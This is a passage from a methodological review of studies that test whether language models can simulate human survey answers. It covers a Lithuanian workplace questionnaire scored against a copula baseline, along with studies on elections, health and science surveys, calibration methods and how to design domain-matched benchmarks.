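Here $\Phi$ converts the number into a percentile, and $F_j^{-1}$ gives the answer to question $j$ at that percentile among real people. If 20 per cent of people chose "strongly disagree", any number below the 20th percentile becomes "strongly disagree". The method contains no information about what the questions mean, and this version also ignores who the respondent is.

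The fair version of the copula, like the floors that Chen and colleagues used, is fitted on people other than those being simulated. The copula scored 0.94 when fitted on all 263 employees, but 0.82 when fitted on the 163 whom the models did not simulate. The best model, MiniMax M3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.81, and the typical model scored about 0.71.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė set a ceiling by scoring the real answers of the 100 employees they simulated against the full sample, which gave 0.89. This ceiling reflects chance differences in who is sampled, whereas the retest ceiling in Twin-2K-500 measured how consistently people answered the same questions twice.

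| | Total | Distribution | Correlation | Reliability | Indirect effect | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted on the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Each question drawn separately | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

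The last row is a real example of the coin-toss simulation. It matches every question's distribution almost perfectly, but its answers are almost unrelated to one another. A demographic lookup, which matched or beat the models in the surveys used by Chen and colleagues, scored only 0.59 here, and its score for correlations was 0.17.

Both human-based figures come from comparing employees with a sample that includes them. The full sample of 263 contains the 163 employees the copula learned from and the 100 whose answers set the ceiling. A hundred employees from outside the sample would probably score below 0.89. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 53 employees with the rest of the sample, the real answers scored 0.83, though a group that small also gives noisier correlations. The models' scores had no such overlap, and the models needed no completed questionnaires, so their tie with the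 copula is a better result than it first appears.

### How much depends on one number

However, MiniMax M3 reached that tie mainly through its indirect effect, which almost exactly matched the human 0.16. The indirect effect in the real answers of the 100 employees differed from that value by about 0.15. A sample of 100 is evidently too small to estimate the effect precisely, so a nearly perfect match is probably partly luck, especially for the best of 37 models. If MiniMax M3 had scored the same as the real employees on the indirect effect, its total would have been about 0.76.

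GLM 5.2 had the opposite result. It did better than MiniMax M3 on both distributions and correlations, but its indirect effect was at least four times the human one, and it finished near the bottom overall. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ranked the models on distribution, correlation and reliability alone, GLM 5.2 came seventh and MiniMax M3 twenty-second.

The indirect-effect score also penalizes simulations with no effect only lightly. Drawing the answers to each question separately removes the relationship and makes the effect zero. Because zero is only 0.16 from the correct value, this method still scores 0.67, compared with 0.71 for real answers.

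The weights were fixed before any model answered a question, so they weren't chosen to suit the result, but other weights are just as defensible. With five equal weights, the best model scores 0.79 and the copula fitted on other people scores 0.77. With more weight on the indirect effect and group differences, the model scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70. If only correlation and reliability count, both score 0.89, but the best model is then a different one, MiniMax M2.7. We therefore can't tell from the total whether the models or the copula did better. On distributions, the copula was clearly ahead of every model under any weighting.

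### What the models got right

The models did reproduce the general pattern of relationships. In 36 of the 37 models, all except Grok 4.20, better attitudes to change went with higher engagement and, through it, better performance. In every model, answers to questions on the same subject, such as performance, were more closely related than answers to questions on different subjects.

The simulated scores also varied with role and education much as real employees' scores did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a persona, kept the others the same and had the model answer again. Changing a non-manager to a manager moved the scores by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing education from secondary to university moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Both changes moved the scores in the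 right direction more than 99 per cent of the time. Changing the persona's sex moved the scores by only 0.06, and the real employees showed no clear difference between men and women.

This result is more favourable than the exaggerated group differences that Chen and colleagues found, though results varied widely between models around the average. The effect of role ranged from 0.18 in Llama 4 Maverick to 0.98 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is about twice the human difference. The human figure for education comes from only 15 people with secondary schooling. The human and simulated figures also measure slightly different things, because real managers may differ from other staff in education or sector as well as role, while the simulation changed only the role.

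### Too little variety

Each simulated employee's answers varied too little from question to question. Across the 68 questions, a real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee's. The two ends of the scale made up 27 per cent of real employees' answers and about 5 per cent of simulated ones. The midpoint was far more common in the simulated answers.

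The models' answers also blurred distinctions between related attitudes. The questionnaire has 12 pairs of neighbouring subscales, such as the energy people feel at work and their dedication to it. By a standard test, people's answers failed to separate four of these pairs, while the models' answers failed to separate about eight on average. A program trained to tell simulated employees from real ones did so almost perfectly, but it could not distinguish respondents generated by the copula from real ones.

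Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models respond to the statement "I don't like changes" 20 times for each of 30 employees. GPT-5.4 mini chose "disagree", the second-lowest option, in 552 of 560 usable replies. Its average of 1.99 was very close to the human average of 2.07, but its answers showed almost none of the differences between people.

Gemini 3 Flash's answers varied about as much as those of the real employees, but it gave the high and low answers to the wrong people. Its answers depended almost entirely on how relevant the persona had rated the changes, with a correlation of −0.94. Among all 263 real employees, that correlation was −0.14. One woman who rated the changes as highly relevant disliked change more than anyone else in the group, with an answer of 4 out of 5. In 20 simulations of her, the model answered 2 every time but one, when it answered 1. Across all 31 models, the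 simulated answers had an average correlation of 0.05 with those of the employees they represented.

Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in the European Social Survey, where the persona detail closest in meaning to a question tended to dominate the answer. When they removed the most influential detail, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 attitudes.

Simple remedies did little to improve the results. Telling six of the models to use the full scale and vary their answers as real people do raised the standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.99, but the total score only from 0.66 to 0.68. Including three real employees' completed questionnaires in the prompt did not help. Averaging the answers of all 37 models gave a score of 0.56, worse than any model alone, because it removed even more of the differences between employees.

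### Relationships that people did not show

Such errors can mislead a researcher who uses simulated answers to look for causes. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė picked seven possible indirect effects for which the human data gave no clear evidence. When they pooled the simulated employees from all the models, four of the seven appeared clearly. In one, employees who thought well of change felt better about it and therefore performed their tasks better. This effect was 0.23 in the simulated data but 0.05 among real employees, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

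Pooling overstates the certainty because it treats 37 versions of the same hundred people as 3,700 separate employees. When the models were tested one at a time, the typical model produced two of the seven effects. The simulated effects may have some real basis, since all seven pointed in the same direction as the weak human estimates and a survey of 263 people could easily miss a small effect. But the four clear ones were between two and seven times as large as the human estimates. Whether or not the effects are real, the researcher would believe in strong relationships that the real survey does not support.

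A further test used the simulated employees to predict the performance of real ones. A regression fitted to real employees' attitudes, engagement and performance explained 28 per cent of the variation in performance among other real employees. Regressions fitted to simulated employees did worse, on average, than predicting the same performance for everyone, though those for four of the 37 models matched the human result. MiniMax M3 was not one of the four, which is another reason to distrust its near-perfect indirect effect.

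### Which questions were hardest

To see what made a question hard to simulate, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the average distribution error on each of the 68 questions with that question's features. Three features together explained 61 per cent of the differences in error: the questionnaire the question came from, whether it was worded in the opposite direction, and its length.

The size of the errors depended mostly on which questionnaire a question came from. Errors were largest on work engagement, smaller on performance, and smallest on the two sets of questions about change. They were slightly larger on questions with opposite wording, and question length made no difference. All the engagement questions had seven answer options, while all the others had five, so the larger errors on engagement may come from the subject or from the scale, and the data can't separate the two.

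Language had some effect on the simulated answers. The same persona's average answer to a question differed by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English versions, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. No employees answered in English, so the results cannot show which version was closer to how people would have responded.

### One small sample from an unusual spring

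The human sample is narrow. Šarkauskaitė collected it for a master's thesis, recruiting through professional and personal contacts. Of the respondents, 76 per cent were women, and most were under 40. Even a model that perfectly described Lithuanian employees in general would still differ from this sample in some ways.

The timing may matter even more, because the survey ran in March and April 2020, during the country's first Covid lockdown, when many organisations were changing quickly and not by choice. Attitudes to change, and their link with engagement, could well have been different a year earlier. Participants also rated their own performance. These limitations make the exact scores a poor guide to other workplaces, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the models' answers varied too little, since studies of much larger and more representative samples agree.

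### The same pattern in other attitudes

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured the share of variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension could explain. When this share is high, someone who knows a person's position on one issue can guess most of the others. The share was substantially higher for simulated Americans than for real ones, and the simulated answers lacked the weaker, secondary patterns in real people's opinions.

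Holding the persona's traits constant weakened these links far more in the models than in people. The simulated opinions are apparently correlated largely because the same few personal details influence all of them, much as the relevance rating influenced the Lithuanian answers. Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern using a different measure. Real Europeans' answers to 15 attitude questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions, while the simulated answers varied along about five.

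The Gaussian copula is a hard baseline to beat in another study too. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. They focused on the people with the poorest matches and divided their distance by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulation is as close as another human sample would be.

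On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. Drawing every question separately scored 1.16, and the copula scored 1.04. The order was the same on the American election survey. More capable models and longer prompts brought some results close to the separate draws or made them better, but none beat the copula. Correcting the models' answer distributions also made them better than the separate draws, so wrong distributions account for only part of the gap. However, this copula was fitted to the same people it was scored against, which gave it an advantage of 0.11 in the Lithuanian study.

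Simulated answers lose at least as much variety when the task is to choose between policies instead of rating statements. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave three families of models the same pairs of policy proposals that adults in Chile, France and Brazil had chosen between. In the main comparisons, the variance in the simulated people's preferences was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the human variance. Labelling the ends of the left-right scale in the prompt as extreme left and extreme right made the simulated political divisions more realistic, but it did not make the preferences more varied, and in Chile it made them less varied.

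## Whether differences between domains come from the subject matter

The seven benchmarks cover subjects from novels to working life, but the people, the question formats and the scores change along with the subject.

| Benchmark and subject | Source of questions | People | Level of fidelity | Floor | Ceiling | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT Book Opinions: taste in books | Written for the study | 346 online raters | Group | Equal shares, distance 0.223 | None | Distance 0.265 with a persona |
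| SocioBench: ten social subjects | One international survey programme | 5,000 people, 25 to 39 countries per subject | Individual | Random guessing, 19 to 26% | None | GPT-4o right 39% of the time |
| SimBench: opinions, dilemmas, jokes and more | 20 existing datasets | 10 to 69,000 answers per question | Group | Equal shares, score 0 | None | Best model scores 41 out of 100 |
| Two general surveys: US attitudes and world values | Existing surveys | 14,704 Americans; 91,774 people in 63 countries | Both | Demographic lookup, 59% and 39% | None | Best models right 59% and 28% of the time |
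| Verasight: six subjects | Sent in by researchers and pollsters | 2,000 US adults | Group | None | None | Error of 12 points on politics, 23 on health care |
| Twin-2K-500: reasoning and prices | Classic experiments and a pricing study | 2,058 US adults | Individual | Random guessing, 59% | Same people again, 82% | Accuracy of 72% |
| Lithuanian questionnaire: attitudes at work | Existing questionnaires | 263 employees | Whole questionnaire | Copula, 0.82 | Real answers, 0.89 | Best model scores 0.81 |

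The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the subjects, because the scoring methods differ. Twin-2K-500 gives credit for near misses and SocioBench doesn't, so equally good predictions could score 72 per cent on Twin-2K-500 and 39 per cent on SocioBench. To learn whether subject matter affects the results, a researcher has to change the subject while keeping the models and the scoring method the same.

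### Three surveys and three ways of answering

Meister and colleagues did this for books and opinions, and varied the elicitation method. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues extended the approach to science and health in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025). They used 14 questions from a 2018 international Wellcome Trust and Gallup survey on science and public health, 38 from OpinionQA and 40 from the World Values Survey. Their main results cover one model each from the Claude, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, all now well behind the current generation.

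They tried getting one choice from the model under each of five wordings of the prompt, getting five choices under the same wording, and having the model state the whole distribution. Their score, alignment, turns the Wasserstein distance $W$ between two distributions into a percentage, where $N$ is the number of options:

$$\text{alignment}=100\left(1-\frac{W(p,q)}{N-1}\right)$$

The paper's illustration shows how much the score depends on the method. Suppose that 25 per cent of people trust doctors a lot, 50 per cent somewhat, 10 per cent not much and 15 per cent not at all. A model that picks "a lot" all five times scores 62, and one that picks "somewhat" all five times scores 78, though neither shows how opinion divides. A model that gives the shares as 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent scores 82.

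The table gives averages over the five models. "Calibrated" means after a correction with human data.

| Alignment (%) | Science and health | US opinion | World values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, five wordings, no persona | 62.8 | 75.2 | 54.4 |
| The same, calibrated | 83.8 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| Stated distribution, no persona | 82.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| The same, calibrated | 87.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
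| Stated distribution, demographic persona | 84.0 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| The same, calibrated | 88.3 | 86.5 | 83.9 |

When models gave single answers with no persona, US opinion led science and health by 12.4 points. When the same models stated distributions for the same questions, the lead fell to 1.2 points, and with demographic details in the prompt, science and health led by 0.6. About eleven of the 12.4 points therefore depended on how the researchers got the answers, so the original lead doesn't show that models know far more about American opinion than about trust in science.

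One small model, OLMo 2 7B, accounts for almost all of the last 1.2 points. Without it, the stated distributions average 88.0 on US opinion and 87.9 on science and health.

World values scored lowest on average under every method, and were still 8.9 points below US opinion when the models stated distributions without a persona. The subject matter could explain this, but so could the design of the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries and often uses ten-point scales. The hardest domain also differs between models, as OLMo reversed this ranking too, with 86.6 on world values and 65.4 on US opinion.

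### What calibration removes

Kambhatla and colleagues calibrated the answers by fitting a regression for each combination of survey, model, prompt type and elicitation method. Each regression uses the share that a model gives an option to predict the share that people would give it. A program then rescales the predictions to add up to 100 per cent. As the researchers describe it, the regression uses only the size of each share, not the question or the option, so it can correct a model's general overconfidence but not errors specific to a subject such as vaccines.

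Correcting overconfidence alone can help a lot. In the example about doctors, moving each stated share halfway towards 25 per cent gives 42.5, 22.5, 22.5 and 12.5, and raises the alignment from 82 to 90. Moving them all the way to 25 per cent, which discards the model's estimates entirely, still gives an alignment of 88.

In the real data, calibration raised alignment in 94.8 per cent of the combinations, with an average improvement of 16.3 per cent. Between one and ten human answer distributions usually gave most of the benefit, which is consistent with calibration correcting a general tendency of the model rather than adding facts about the subject. With single answers, calibration reduced US opinion's lead in alignment over science and health from 12.4 points to 5.6, and its lead over world values from 20.8 to 8.8. With stated distributions, science and health moved ahead of US opinion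 by 0.9 points without a persona and by 1.8 with one.

The gap with world values may have narrowed because calibration often gave the models' answers no weight. Of the 15 calibrated world-values scores without a persona, nine are exactly 80.3, and they come from four models and all three elicitation methods. Three of the models also have identical scores for each income group. The models' answers were probably useless as predictors, so the regression gave every option the same share, and 80.3 would be the score of equal shares. Before calibration, the stated distributions of four of the five models scored below 80.3, so they were probably less accurate than equal shares on these questions.

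The gaps that remain after calibration are measured on very few questions. Kambhatla and colleagues held out a tenth of the questions for testing and report results only for those. A tenth of 14 questions is one or two, and a tenth of 38 or 40 is about four. One unusual question about vaccines could move the science and health score by several points.

The choice of respondents affects scores as much as the choice of survey. When the prompt named no region, the stated distributions for the same science and health questions scored 86.3 against Western Europeans' answers and 69.7 against Central Africans' answers. Calibration helped most in regions where the models had done badly, and it slightly lowered the scores for Northern Europe and for Australia and New Zealand.

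### A comparison in which politics did worse

The claim that politics is the easiest subject comes mainly from Verasight's survey of submitted questions, where Morris and Leff found that error was lowest on politics. But a comparison of two other surveys gives the opposite impression.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares simulated and real individuals on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large US political survey, and on 68 of the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500. Under the same accuracy formula, agreement averaged 61.1 per cent on the political questions and 75.7 per cent on the Twin-2K-500 questions.

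Their main interest was where to spend a limited budget for human answers. A researcher can estimate the average answer to a question by combining many simulated answers $\hat y$ with a few real ones $y$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda\hat y_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\lambda\hat y_i\right)$$

The first sum is the average of $m$ simulated answers, and the second corrects it using answers from $n$ real people. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulation counts. The best weight depends on whether the model gives higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves. If the model gives everyone the same answer, the best weight is zero, even if that answer is close to the true average.

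By this test the simulation was useless for 40 of the 133 political questions, or 30 per cent. Many of these were on polarised topics, including five of the eight questions on Ukraine, seven of the nine on Gaza and the 2024 presidential vote, where the model gave nearly identical answers for every respondent. The best weight was zero for 28 of the 116 questions that were not about Ukraine or Gaza. By contrast, the model was right 95 per cent of the time on whether the respondent was registered to vote, and the best weight was 0.49.

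Twin-2K-500 had a larger share of useless predictions than the political survey (26 out of 68, or 38 per cent), although the political survey looks worse on average agreement. Much of that 38 per cent probably comes from a single task, the guessing game in which simulated people always chose the best strategy. The game supplies 16 of the 68 questions. Its average weight was 0.00, but its accuracy was still 76.6 per cent.

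### Why the rankings disagree

Morris and Leff compared politics with health care, technology and daily life, while Ye and Yoganarasimhan compared it with experiments on judgement. A model could therefore do better on politics than on health care, and worse on politics than on the experiments, without any contradiction.

The personas differed too. Verasight's included party, ideology and 2024 vote for every question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's political personas had party registration but no ideology or past vote, so the model had to predict a presidential vote that Verasight's prompt stated. Their Twin-2K-500 predictions used profiles containing hundreds of each person's earlier answers. They also used different models, GPT-4o for Twin-2K-500 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the political survey. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may have made the model less likely to express partisan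 preferences, in which case the political results would reflect the model's training rather than how predictable voters are.

The accuracy formula also gives higher scores on questions where people's answers lie close together. Always giving the majority answer scores only 61 per cent on a yes-or-no question that divides people 61 to 39, well below what a constant answer can score on a long scale. With all scales converted to 0 to 1, the variance of people's answers averaged 0.110 on Twin-2K-500 and at least 0.146 on the political questions. Some of the 14.6-point difference in agreement would therefore appear even if the model had equally little information about both sets of answers.

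Finally, Verasight scored whole populations, while Ye and Yoganarasimhan scored individuals. In the later Verasight test of 16 mostly political questions, Morris and colleagues found an average error of 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. The model's estimates for each party were too close to an even split. These errors can cancel out in the national figure because the parties often lean in opposite directions on political questions. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans support a policy, and the two groups are the same size, predicting 50 per cent for both gives the correct national figure but an error of 30 points in each party.

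### Variation within politics

Errors on political questions differ widely, though they should be similar if subject matter determined fidelity. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) show this in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and divided its respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. GPT-4o mini then estimated each group's answers to each question, 1,680 combinations in all.

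When the model stated a distribution, the normalised Wasserstein distance averaged 0.090 (an alignment of about 91), with a standard deviation of 0.068 and a range from almost zero to 0.396. When the model instead answered 20 times as a member of the group, the distance was 0.107 higher on average, equivalent to about 11 points of alignment. The questions and people were the same in both cases, but this difference is almost as large as the 12.4-point gap between US opinion and science and health.

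Gong and colleagues then tried to predict the error from the group, the prompt, the number of options and a numerical representation of the question's text. The number of options had no statistically significant effect. It could still matter on other benchmarks, because Gong and colleagues used only questions with two, four or five options, and their measure, unlike Verasight's average error per option, adjusts for the length of the scale. Ideology had a small effect, with distances about 0.015 higher for conservatives than for moderates.

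The best regression explained 53 per cent of the variation in error on questions it had not seen. It did slightly better on these than on the questions used to fit it, so the test questions may have been unusually easy to predict. The result still suggests that differences between political questions are partly systematic. For the repeated single answers, the same approach did worse than predicting the average error for every question.

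Abortion and attitudes to race and gender are controversial, but they seemed to have smaller errors than most topics. Gong and colleagues inferred this indirectly from the numbers representing the text. Polarised questions may therefore be easy when a model states how a group divides but hard when it has to give separate answers for individuals, as in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's results on Ukraine and Gaza.

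Some of what makes answers to a question hard to predict carries over between subjects. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program on the political survey to predict, from a question's text and format, how much uncertainty would remain after using the simulation. Its predictions for Twin-2K-500 had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the actual remaining uncertainty. However, the simulation reduced the variance in Twin-2K-500 by only about 4 per cent on average, so the program was mostly predicting how widely people's answers vary. This variation depends on the format as well as the subject, since yes-or-no answers always fall at the two ends of the scale.

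### Three questions on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court

Krsteski and colleagues tested the same models on health, economics and politics, but the ranking of the subjects by error depended on the method. With demographic personas, the error in the average answer was largest for diet and smallest for politics. After the researchers trained the models on earlier answers from the same surveys, the order reversed, with errors of 7 per cent for diet, 34 per cent for economics and 63 per cent for politics.

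The training data probably explains the reversal. The diet survey had asked the same people the same question on an earlier day, so the models learned from real answers to the question they were tested on. For economics and politics, they learned from earlier answers to different questions.

Krsteski and colleagues also measured how closely each answer followed the details in the persona. The strongest correlations were 0.51 between party and people's rating of the Supreme Court, 0.23 between income and their view of their own living standards, and 0.22 between gender and what they ate. Squaring these shows that the best single detail accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in the political answers and 5 per cent in each of the others. Hu and Collier found the same advantage for politics, but a comparison with only one question per subject can't show whether the difference is typical.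 Answers to a political question about trust in local officials, for example, might well follow party much less closely.

### A design that separates the causes

A better test would ask the same people questions from several domains. Twin-2K-500 shows that this is practical. Using one group removes differences in country, recruitment and survey year. Repeating some questions in each domain measures how consistently people answer them, which gives a separate ceiling for simulation accuracy in that domain.

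Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, used that panel to vary what a persona contains. They gave three models a person's answers to one of 15 psychological questionnaires and had them complete another as that person. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged only 0.15 to 0.21. When one model, Llama 3.1 70B, received answers to 14 questionnaires instead of one, its average correlation rose from about 0.20 to 0.42.

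Lee and Wang also checked whether the models reproduced the relationships between questionnaires found in human answers. Agreement was 0.78 to 0.81 for moderately related pairs and 0.59 to 0.66 for more distant ones. Part of this drop is statistical, because the human correlations vary less among distant pairs, leaving less of a pattern to match. Even so, how predictable the same people appear can depend on which of their answers the model has seen.

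The matched study should therefore give each domain equally informative personas. One version of the prompt could contain only demographics, and another could add a few relevant details for every domain, such as party for politics, recent doctor's visits for health and the last few purchases for consumer taste. Details about one subject can't be expected to help with the others. Even within politics, *Latent-Predisposition Personas* shows that saying where a person departs from the party line affects answers only on the issues the prompt mentions.

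Each domain also needs the same types of question, covering opinions, experiences and behaviour. In benchmarks, political questions tend to be about opinions and health questions about experiences, so the effect of subject matter can't be separated from the effect of question type. In a matched set, the politics questions might cover whether voting should be compulsory, how long the person waited at the polling station and whether they have given money to a campaign. The health questions might cover whether vaccination should be compulsory, how easy it was to get an appointment and how often the person exercises.

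Most questions could use the same five-point scales. For some of them, a random half of participants could get a version with two options, which would change the number of options but not the subject. The models would give a distribution of answers for each question and also answer as individual respondents, because the two methods can produce different rankings. The study should include several models, since Shor and colleagues found substantial differences among 18 models on policy questions alone.

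A regression could then estimate what each feature contributes to the error $E_q$ on question $q$:

$$E_q=\alpha+\delta_{\text{domain}}+\tau_{\text{type}}+\beta_1k_q+\beta_2H_q+\beta_3R_q+\varepsilon_q$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline and $k_q$ is the number of options. $H_q$ is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how evenly people divide among the options. $R_q$ is demographic predictability, the share of the variation in people's answers that a statistical model can explain from the persona, tested on people left out of the fitting. The type term $\tau$ distinguishes questions about opinions, experiences and behaviour. The domain term $\delta$ is the difference that remains between domains, such as health and politics, for questions that are alike in all these respects, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

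Hu and colleagues' regression on SimBench can't isolate the effect of subject matter. Each SimBench dataset also has its own people and format, so the dataset term combines effects that the matched study would separate.

The raw gap between domains still matters when the domain term is small. If politics is easier to simulate because party predicts so many political answers, controlling for that predictability removes a real advantage. A pollster deciding where to use simulated respondents should look at the raw gap on the kinds of question and persona the pollster will use. The adjusted gap estimates whether a model would still do worse on health than on politics if it had equally useful information about the people.

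The study would need about 80 questions per domain to reliably detect a gap of 0.03 between two domains' average errors, if errors in every domain vary as much as in Gong and colleagues' political set, where the standard deviation was 0.068. With 80 questions per domain, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.01, compared with about 0.03 for nine questions per domain, slightly more than Verasight averaged. If the other predictors explained half of the variation, about 40 questions per domain might be enough. Five domains would then take some 200 questions, well below the 500 that the Twin-2K-500 participants answered.

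### A gap that disappears

A model's accuracy can differ between domains even when the subject matter has no effect. In an invented example, a model answers 20 questions about politics and 20 about health. Its average total variation distance is 0.10 on opinion questions and 0.25 on questions about personal experiences, whatever the subject. If more of the health questions ask about personal experiences, its average distance will be larger on health than on politics.

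| | Politics | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions, distance 0.10 | 16 | 4 |
| Experience questions, distance 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| Average distance, all questions | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Average distance, four questions of each type | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The average error over all 20 political questions is (16 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.25)/20 = 0.13, and the same calculation for health gives 0.22, so the health error looks about 70 per cent larger. If the researcher compares four opinion and four experience questions from each domain, both averages are 0.175.

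A difference that comes from the subject matter would remain after matching. If the model's distances on health were 0.14 for opinions and 0.29 for experiences, with politics unchanged, the raw gap between health and politics would be 0.13, and matching would reduce it to 0.04.
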